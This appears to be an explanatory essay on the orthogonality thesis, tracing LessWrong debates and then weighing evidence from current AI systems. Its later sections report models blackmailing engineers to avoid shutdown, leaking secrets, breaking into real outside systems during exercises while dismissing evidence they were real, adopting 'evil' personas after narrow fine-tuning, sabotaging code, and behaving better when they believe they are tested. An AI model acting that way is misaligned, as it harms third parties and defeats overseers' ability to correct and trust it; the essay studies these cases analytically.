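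Yudkowsky explained the thesis on X as the claim that if a superintelligence can calculate which actions would fill a galaxy with paperclips, one can "just as easily" have a superintelligence that carries them out. This is the strong form of the thesis, which holds that wanting an outcome requires no more of a mind than working out how to bring it about. It differs from both claims in Belrose's dilemma. The explainer quotes a shorter version, "preferences are no harder to embody than to calculate".

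One LessWrong commenter wrote an interpretation of what Yudkowsky had meant, based on his writing from a decade earlier, and only then read the posts on X. The interpretation matched the posts, so the commenter concluded that the accusation of rewriting history was false. The commenter deserves credit for writing the interpretation first, but it was broader than the thesis. It combined the claim that an intelligence can have any goal with the claim that most arbitrarily selected goals are bad, much as randomly rearranging the atoms in someone's body could in theory cure cancer but would almost certainly kill the patient. The commenter concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence with random goals and expect it to become good as it gets smarter.

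The reference entry is better evidence that Yudkowsky's meaning had not changed. People were discussing the entry by 2016, and in it Yudkowsky makes the same inference using his example of aliens who pay for paperclips.

The wording of the strong form has varied. In one version that people quote on LessWrong, there is no extra difficulty "in creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal". In the entry, the phrase is "in the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal". "Existence" refers to the finished agent, whereas "creating" suggests the work of building it. Someone who learned the thesis from the first version could reasonably think Yudkowsky had retreated when he insisted on the second, even if he had meant the same thing all along.

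### Is the possibility claim trivial?

A LessWrong user called tailcalled answered Belrose with an example of someone who had needed the thesis. Without it, a person might think that the way to improve the world is to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, because it would figure out the meaning of life and then achieve it. Tailcalled wrote that a certain "E. Yudkowsky" had once argued this way, until the reasoning of "Eliezer Y." changed his mind. Both names refer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the joke makes the fair point that a claim can be obvious today because somebody once had to argue for it.

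Several people objected that this showed less than it seemed to. One said the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1 and so has almost no implications for safety. Another parodied the argument by saying the thesis must be wrong because some people who accept it want to stop building advanced AI. The parody is a good reply if tailcalled meant to prove the thesis true by showing that it was useful, but tailcalled was mainly responding to the charge that the thesis is trivial.

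The dispute also extended to Yudkowsky's old argument that a superintelligence would help with almost any ultimate goal, whether joy, truth, freedom or God. A commenter thought this argument already assumed that an AI could have many different goals, so the thesis could hardly refute it. The reply was that the argument remains just as valid if one replaces "achieve the meaning of life" with "convert the world into paperclips", and since nobody wants a superintelligence that makes paperclips, something must be wrong with the argument. But the substitution is persuasive only to someone who thinks a superintelligence might have such a goal.

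The commenter answered that the thesis could equally be a reason to hurry. If an AI can have any goal, people "just" need to build one whose goal is to improve the world, and the thesis doesn't make that sound difficult. This is correct, and it shows that the possibility claim alone is of little use in deciding what to do.

Another participant thought that people use the thesis to bring in unstated assumptions about what goals are like. The space of possible minds contains agents with fixed goals, agents whose goals drift at random, agents that let people correct their goals, and systems with no goals at all. The reasoning that supports orthogonality implies that any of these could be highly intelligent. If correctable agents are possible, the thesis doesn't imply that developers must get an AI's goals right on the first attempt. That claim needs a separate argument that powerful AIs will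 settle on fixed goals and defend them.

### The 2024 exchange about Bostrom's book

In 2024 Belrose turned her criticism to Bostrom, first in a video interview with Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher, and then on LessWrong. She thought that the seventh and eighth chapters of *Superintelligence*, read most straightforwardly, committed "a possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". Otherwise, she argued, Bostrom would have had little need to mention such a weak thesis. She called this "pretty damning" because the book had changed many people's careers, including hers.

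A defender of the thesis replied that it counted as "trivial" in her scheme, though "extremely obvious from my perspective" described it better, since some people deny it. The defender conceded that people quote the thesis as if it implied that misalignment is likely, and that this is a motte and bailey in practice. They could not recall Bostrom or Yudkowsky doing so without further argument, but would not have been very surprised to find an example, particularly from Bostrom.

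They then considered Bostrom's remark that the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic" goal. According to the defender, Bostrom used the thesis to warn against blithely assuming that a superintelligence would be benevolent, and used a separate claim, that simple goals are technically easier to build in, to suggest that such goals might be more likely. The defender rejected the claim about ease and expected Bostrom's arguments for it to be weak, at least in hindsight. But basing a forecast on a bad premise is a different mistake from inferring that something is probable because it is possible.

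The defender has the stronger argument on this point, since Bostrom does state the premise about ease and needed the thesis only to answer readers who assumed that a superintelligence would outgrow a silly goal. But Belrose was describing how the chapters read, and the defender partly agreed with her. The defender wrote that it would have been "considerably better" if Bostrom had named the fallacy and disclaimed it, and that Bostrom deserved part of the blame for the misinterpretations likely to follow.

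Belrose thought the thesis was trivially true only under bad definitions of "intelligence" and "goal", and she called the strong form "pretty obviously false". She argued that knowledge and skills are not neutral between values, and that some goals are much harder to instill in an AI because the relevant training data are harder to find. She thought Yudkowsky ignored this because he was still imagining a brain that someone programs in a basement. She cited Robin Hanson's argument that intelligence consists mostly of "content", meaning the many particular things a mind has learned.

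The defender agreed that current technology makes some goals harder to instill than others, but distinguished how well an AI pursues a goal from whether it pursues the goal at all. For example, a system trained on very little medical data might aim to cure a disease but be bad at it. Another participant asked for an example of knowledge that favors some values over others. Someone else pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, had learned without human data, using only a simulation of the game.

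Belrose's objection is strong against the "creating" version of the strong form, at least if the AI has to be created by training. The explainer attributes a similar view to Beren Millidge, who considers the strong form false for modern deep learning. It also describes the strong form as the claim that "creating AI systems with arbitrary goals" involves no special difficulty, so these critics did not invent the claim they were attacking. A shortage of training data does not count against the "existence" version, because the agent could exist even if nobody had the data to produce it.

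### The 2026 post on selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post by the LessWrong user lumpenspace, revived the dispute in 2026. In it, lumpenspace grants that a genius paperclip maximizer could exist, but focuses on which AIs would arise, survive and win if many of them competed and improved themselves. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace argues that goals which lead directly to more intelligence and more options have "a systematic Darwinian advantage" over goals that don't.

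The reasoning starts from the difficulty of keeping a silly goal. As an AI learns more, it may change the basic terms in which it describes the world, as people did when they stopped thinking of solid objects as solid all the way through. A paperclip maximizer would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every such change. It would also have to keep caring about paperclips after learning that this goal was an accident of training, refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, and hold off rivals that don't face these difficulties.

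Lumpenspace acknowledges the standard reply that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather resources "for now" and make its paperclips later. An AI can see that intelligence is useful without valuing it for its own sake. But Lumpenspace argues that the burden remains, and that even a small burden could matter in a long competition.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the length of the competition. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and grow in the same way, except that one loses an extra 1% of its resources each round because of its goal. After *n* rounds:

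Resources of the burdened AI as a share of its rival's = 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

The share is 0.90 after ten rounds, about 0.37 after 100, and about 0.00004 after 1,000. If one AI took permanent control of the world after only ten rounds, the burden might not have affected which AI it was. The post gives no estimate of the burden or the number of rounds.

Lumpenspace called this possibility of early, permanent control "the strongest card" on the other side, but answered in the post that ruling everything remains a very hard problem, which would keep rewarding intelligence. In the comments, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire had dominated their worlds without escaping competition. The examples are imperfect because empires had foreign rivals and had to replace each generation of rulers, while a single AI might have neither problem.

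Other commenters doubted that selection favors intelligence. One noted that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and suggested that simple agents that copied themselves quickly might overwhelm sophisticated ones. Another argued that thinking uses energy, so competition removes any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. On this view, the eventual winners could be machines like locusts, just smart enough to spread through space and consume what they find. Supporters of the post replied that intelligence also helps obtain energy, as humans have shown. Both sides were discussing what competition would favor, which is the right subject for a forecast.

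### The objection that the strong form is about design

One critic could not tell whom the post was arguing against. On this critic's reading, both the weak and the strong forms concern someone who builds a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, in a universe without competing agents. On that reading, the strong form is the claim that the builder could give the mind any goal, with extra difficulty only in proportion to the goal's complexity. It does not apply to minds that people grow by training or to minds that compete. The critic called the idea that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition "trivially false".

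The critic did not claim that even the strong form was certainly true. A difficult case is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. The goal is easy to state, but the false belief might interfere with much of the AI's other reasoning and make its mind much harder to build than one would expect from the goal alone.

Lumpenspace replied that the strong thesis says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, "that is what I am disputing". This explains the ambiguous word "orthogonal" by repeating it. The post also switches between the two claims it was meant to separate. Lumpenspace begins by denying that a self-improving AI "should be expected" to stay bound to a thin goal, but in a note added at the top welcomes the news if no one thinks an AI "can" do so. Another commenter asked which of the two lumpenspace meant. If lumpenspace was denying that an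 AI "can" stay bound to such a goal, that contradicts the post's concession that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist.

One defender also conceded that keeping a goal intact through deep changes in understanding takes careful effort, and said this is close to the core of the view that alignment is hard. Lumpenspace had expected this reply, and wondered why defenders worried about the difficulty for good goals but set it aside for silly ones. The question is fair, because if an AI's goals change as it learns, a paperclip maximizer may not stay one. But an AI that starts out caring about people may not stay that way either.

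Commenters also disagreed about how easily new understanding changes goals. One observed that physics students do not change their taste in art or give up sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in an all-powerful God can change what a person lives for. Lumpenspace objected that a college course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. The first commenter answered that in that case the increase in intelligence must be what changes the goals, and that the post had not explained how.

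The post is weakest where it suggests that an AI would abandon a goal after learning that it was an accident of training. A commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that the AI would notice and not care. "I already know my values arose from a mere artifact of evolution," the commenter wrote, "but I still care about them."

Some people do hold the view that the post attacked, however. Lumpenspace described it at one point as the belief that there is a significant risk of an AI becoming superintelligent while still pursuing a worthless goal. The defender who had conceded that goals are hard to keep intact agreed with that statement, but added that the risk depends on several further arguments and that people should keep it separate from the thesis.

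### Would another name help?

Very few people in these disputes defended the claim that an AI's goals will be unrelated to its intelligence:

| Participant | Could a brilliant paperclip maximizer exist? | Are goals unrelated to intelligence in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2023 | Yes | No; learning tends to improve goals |
| Belrose | Only trivially, on definitions she rejects | No; knowledge favors some goals |
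| Belrose's opponent, 2024 | Yes, obviously | Not something the thesis implies |
| *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* | Yes | No; competition favors the pursuit of intelligence |
| The critic who said the strong form is about design | Yes | No; competition makes some goals likelier |

They still disagreed about how dangerous AI is, but the name made it hard to tell where they disagreed. They even used the word "strong" in three ways. Yudkowsky used "strong form" for the claim that an agent need be no more complicated than its goal requires. Aaronson used "strong forms" for claims that education has no effect on morals, and lumpenspace used "strong orthogonality" for a claim about what survives competition.

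A commenter on the 2026 post thought that trying to redefine the original thesis was pointless and distracting, and proposed calling the likelihood claim "empirical orthogonality" or "extended orthogonality" instead. The first name came from lumpenspace, who had defined it clearly but then used it only once more, and had put "Strong Orthogonality" in the title. The commenter recommended choosing one term and sticking to it.

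A separate name would have helped Aaronson, because the word "practical" was dropped from his "practical version" within weeks. It would also make it easier to see when someone answers a forecast by defending a possibility. But "empirical orthogonality" keeps the word that misleads people, and its adjective is also easy to drop. It also names an extreme position that hardly anyone holds. Showing that goals and intelligence are somewhat related in practice would refute empirical orthogonality, but the chance of a catastrophe might still be 2% or 90%.

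Jessica Taylor uses the term "obliqueness" for an intermediate position. An oblique angle is neither a right angle nor zero, and in her view an agent's values and beliefs don't separate cleanly, so some of its values change as it becomes more intelligent. One commenter wished that people had heard this version first, and suggested telling the public, without any geometry, that greater intelligence will affect an AI's values, that nobody knows exactly how, and that people therefore can't assume a more powerful AI will be friendlier.

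Definitions already in circulation also make it harder for new terms to catch on. The explainer says in its qualifications that the thesis makes unaligned superintelligence possible, "not that it is likely", and a footnote rejects the idea that a real design process is equally likely to produce any set of goals. Yet people quote a definition from LessWrong's own page on the thesis, which says that an agent's goals and intelligence "can vary independently". When someone told a critic on the site that Yudkowsky defined the thesis differently, the critic answered that they would have used his definition if they had found it on their first internet search.

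## The behaviour of current AI systems as evidence

Some people treat good behavior by current AI systems as evidence against the orthogonality thesis and bad behavior as evidence for it. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis made the first argument in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Metatrends. He described a safety test in which Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials, whereas newer Claude models did so in none. Diamandis concluded that orthogonality "may be true in principle but not in practice", and that intelligence "may bend toward wisdom".

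Harry Law took a similar view in *Alignment By Default?* (2026), an essay for the Cosmos Institute. Law called the thesis "correct in its most abstract formulation", but argued that if it applied to language models "in a strong sense", more clear cases of catastrophic misalignment should already have appeared.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, came close to the opposite argument in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main concern of current AIs is not human well-being but "to achieve whatever goal you give them". This doesn't confirm the orthogonality thesis, although it describes capable machines that don't share human values. Hinton was describing present systems, and he could be wrong about them even if the thesis is true. In October 2026, Arepo criticized people who use instrumental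 convergence to explain an AI attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### What good and bad behavior can show

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so the politeness of current chatbots cannot refute it. It would be better evidence against the thesis if skilled people repeatedly tried and failed to give a capable machine some ordinary bad goal. So far, researchers have found it easy to push models in bad directions. Sara Hooker, head of the research institute Cohere Labs, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "you can very effectively steer a model toward whatever objective you want". If she is right, that supports Garfinkel's idea of process orthogonality more directly than it supports Bostrom's thesis.

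One capable system with a bad final goal would illustrate the thesis, at least for that system's level of intelligence. Misbehavior alone does not show that a system has such a goal, because a system can do harm by mistake, while following someone's instructions, or while playing a role. Even a clear case would add little evidence, since history already includes brilliant people with terrible goals.

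A forecast is different, because it gains or loses support from how often each kind of goal appears. Suppose two forecasters both accept the orthogonality thesis. The optimist expects a certain training method to give 10% of systems a harmful final goal, and the pessimist expects 60%. An observer who finds them equally credible examines five systems with a perfect test, and all five turn out to be harmless. By Bayes' rule:

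P(optimist is right | five harmless systems) = 0.9<sup>5</sup> / (0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.4<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.98

If one of the five had a harmful goal instead, that system would illustrate the orthogonality thesis, but the observer should still favor the optimist, with a probability of about 0.81. Neither result gives the observer a reason to doubt the thesis, because both forecasters accept it.

The calculation treats the five systems as independent. Models from one company share data and methods, so five good results from the same company are weaker evidence than five from independent systems.

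Diamandis also cites evidence about statistical independence. Researchers gave 75 language models, with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models gave answers closer to human preferences. This counts against the idea that ability and moral judgment are unrelated in the models people build. But the researchers measured the models' answers, and a system can give a good answer without having a good final goal.

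### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect now called emergent misalignment. They took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented insecure code as educational material. The result with educational material suggests that the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the change, and that it mattered what kind of assistant would write such code without a good reason.

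Training on other harmful material has the same effect. Quanta Magazine reported that researchers at Imperial College London produced higher rates of misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports than on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the models' answers as "stereotypically 'evil'". Its partial explanation is that a model can learn to give bad answers on only one subject, but becoming bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution for training to reach.

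The models often seem to be playing a villain. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans said that when OpenAI repeated the original experiment, its model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". He also described a follow-up in which his own team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as a favorite soup or composer. The model then began to identify as Hitler.

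This behaviour is neither random nor alien. Quite different training data led to the same kind of character, one that is common in human writing. But experts surveyed before they learned the result failed to predict it, so someone might call the behaviour random in the sense that nobody intended it.

Emergent misalignment does not clearly reveal a final goal either. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data that made them misbehave, then on data that reversed the change. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original or realigned models did. Training can change a final goal as well as a role, so the reversal doesn't prove that the models had no such goal. But a toxic answer, or a model's rating of itself as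 harmful, is weak evidence that the model is working toward a goal of its own.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how often ordinary training produces malicious models, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data. They are more useful for predicting what kind of misbehavior will follow if harmful data gets into a model's training.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

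The test that Diamandis described comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave models from several developers harmless business goals and placed them in fictional companies. The researchers then threatened a model with replacement or made its goal conflict with the company's new direction. In at least some cases, models from every developer committed harmful acts, such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

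*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether the behavior had spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities. It concluded that the behavior arose mainly because safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no practice at acting independently with software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would, probably because so much science fiction depicts AIs that turn on people.

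To test this explanation, the researchers gave the AI in the scenario other names. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the character was not called Claude, though it also misbehaved under its own name. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training and measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
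|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | Close to zero |

The last result is the most surprising, because the AI in those conversations faces no dilemma and takes no action. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

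The blackmail looks human-like in an unusual way, since it resembles what people have imagined machines doing. Law points to a further human resemblance in the finding by Anthropic's researchers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has patterns of activity that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to commit blackmail.

The test probably does not reveal a final goal. In one transcript, the model reasons that its "primary goal" is to serve American interests and that it cannot do so after being shut down. The researchers had assigned that goal, and survival was a means to it. If survival had been the model's final goal, changing a character's name should not have made so much difference.

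Diamandis took the improvement as evidence that intelligence leads to good values, but the experiment doesn't support this. The researchers changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved by changing some of its training data, without making it more intelligent. This suggests that behavior can vary a lot while ability stays about the same. Diamandis argued that only a smart model can understand moral reasons well enough to learn from them. That may be true, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work at different scales.

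In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, weighs an assigned goal against a harm. They first asked it to compare pairs of goals and pairs of harms, and used its answers to place each goal on a scale of importance and each harm on a scale of severity. They then made it choose between committing a harm to preserve a goal and refusing at the cost of the goal. More important goals pushed the model toward harm, and more severe harms pushed it toward refusal. The sum of these two effects explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model therefore behaved more like a person making a trade-off than like a paperclip maximizer, which would give no weight to the harm in itself.

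### Intrusions into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

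Anthropic identified two faults, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Both were most serious in Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints made it more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real but did not change its actions. When the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet, it gave up its original route to the attack.

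The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also seems to have mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

This looks more like overdone pursuit of a task than a random or alien goal. It resembles overdone obedience, except that a fully obedient model would have kept following the reminder. People also often explain away inconvenient evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Adding clues that it lacked permission made it significantly less likely to proceed.

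Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". This does not settle whether the models want to finish tasks for their own sake or only have a strong habit of persisting. Training that rewards completed tasks could produce either, and the researchers could not find a single root cause. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents.

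The incidents give little reason to expect bizarre goals, but they do give reason to expect harm from machines that pursue ordinary tasks too single-mindedly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate is high for an action that could damage someone else's property.

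### Thorstad's argument from human text

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that a system trained on human text about nearly every area of knowledge is much less likely to learn bizarre goals than the very simple systems involved in some well-known failures. In one of these failures, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks wide experience leaves a system fewer ways to misunderstand what people want.

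Thorstad applies similar reasoning to badly worded instructions. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give people tumors. It refused, and explained that its purpose was to save lives and end suffering. This fits the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge.

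Like Ngo, Thorstad objects to treating a count of possible values as evidence. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady cross the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the most attractive choice. Yet this person did not avoid crime by luck, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly make them more likely to commit one.

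The argument from human text is weaker than this objection to counting, because a model may act differently in a situation than its answers about that situation suggest. Claude Mythos 5, for example, explained away evidence that it could otherwise recognize. Its goal was still ordinary, so the incident is compatible with Thorstad's doubts about bizarre goals, but it is evidence against relying on a model's understanding to prevent harmful shortcuts.

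Current models may not pursue any goal consistently enough for these arguments to apply neatly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given, and found that most do not. Most models could estimate a block's height from unreliable measurements fairly well when that was their only task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, for lacking a strong theoretical framework. Without one, it is hard to decide when a harmful act is evidence of a goal.

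### What tests can miss

*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, responds to optimistic readings of emergent misalignment. They consider the result mildly encouraging, because if bad behaviors come together, training a model to be good in one way might make it good in others. But they doubt this would hold for a superintelligence. The model's idea of goodness might differ from the real thing, for instance if it gives too much weight to social consensus. A model might also play a good character without that character's values controlling everything it does. They compare the character to a "mask" and ask what chooses the mask.

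This reply draws on their argument from training to strange drives, though Carlsmith thinks a system with such drives might still behave safely.

Some evidence from current models supports the concern that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to other situations. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated the situation was real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported that frontier models had sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments.

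A low rate of harm can also have more than one cause. Jaipersaud and Creager separate two of them:

P(harmful action) = P(the model reaches a clear choice) × P(it chooses harm, given that it reaches one)

A model that causes harm in 5% of runs might always reach a point where it can choose harm and do so one time in twenty, or it might reach that point in only a tenth of runs and choose harm in half of them. In one set of simulated office tasks, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached the choice, rather than from refusals. A more capable model might reach it more often.

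Law's argument from the absence of catastrophes has a similar weakness. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. If so, we would expect few catastrophes whatever the models' goals.

The earlier calculation can show how much an imperfect test matters. Suppose a system with a harmful goal passes the test 90% of the time, and a harmless one always passes. The optimist then expects 99% of systems to pass and the pessimist expects 94%. After five passes:

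P(optimist is right | five passes) = 0.99<sup>5</sup> / (0.99<sup>5</sup> + 0.94<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.56

With a perfect test, the same five results would have raised the observer's confidence in the optimist to 98%. Good behavior is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often a system with harmful goals would pass. Researchers can investigate this by training models to have hidden harmful goals and checking whether their tests find them, though the results might not apply to a much more capable system.
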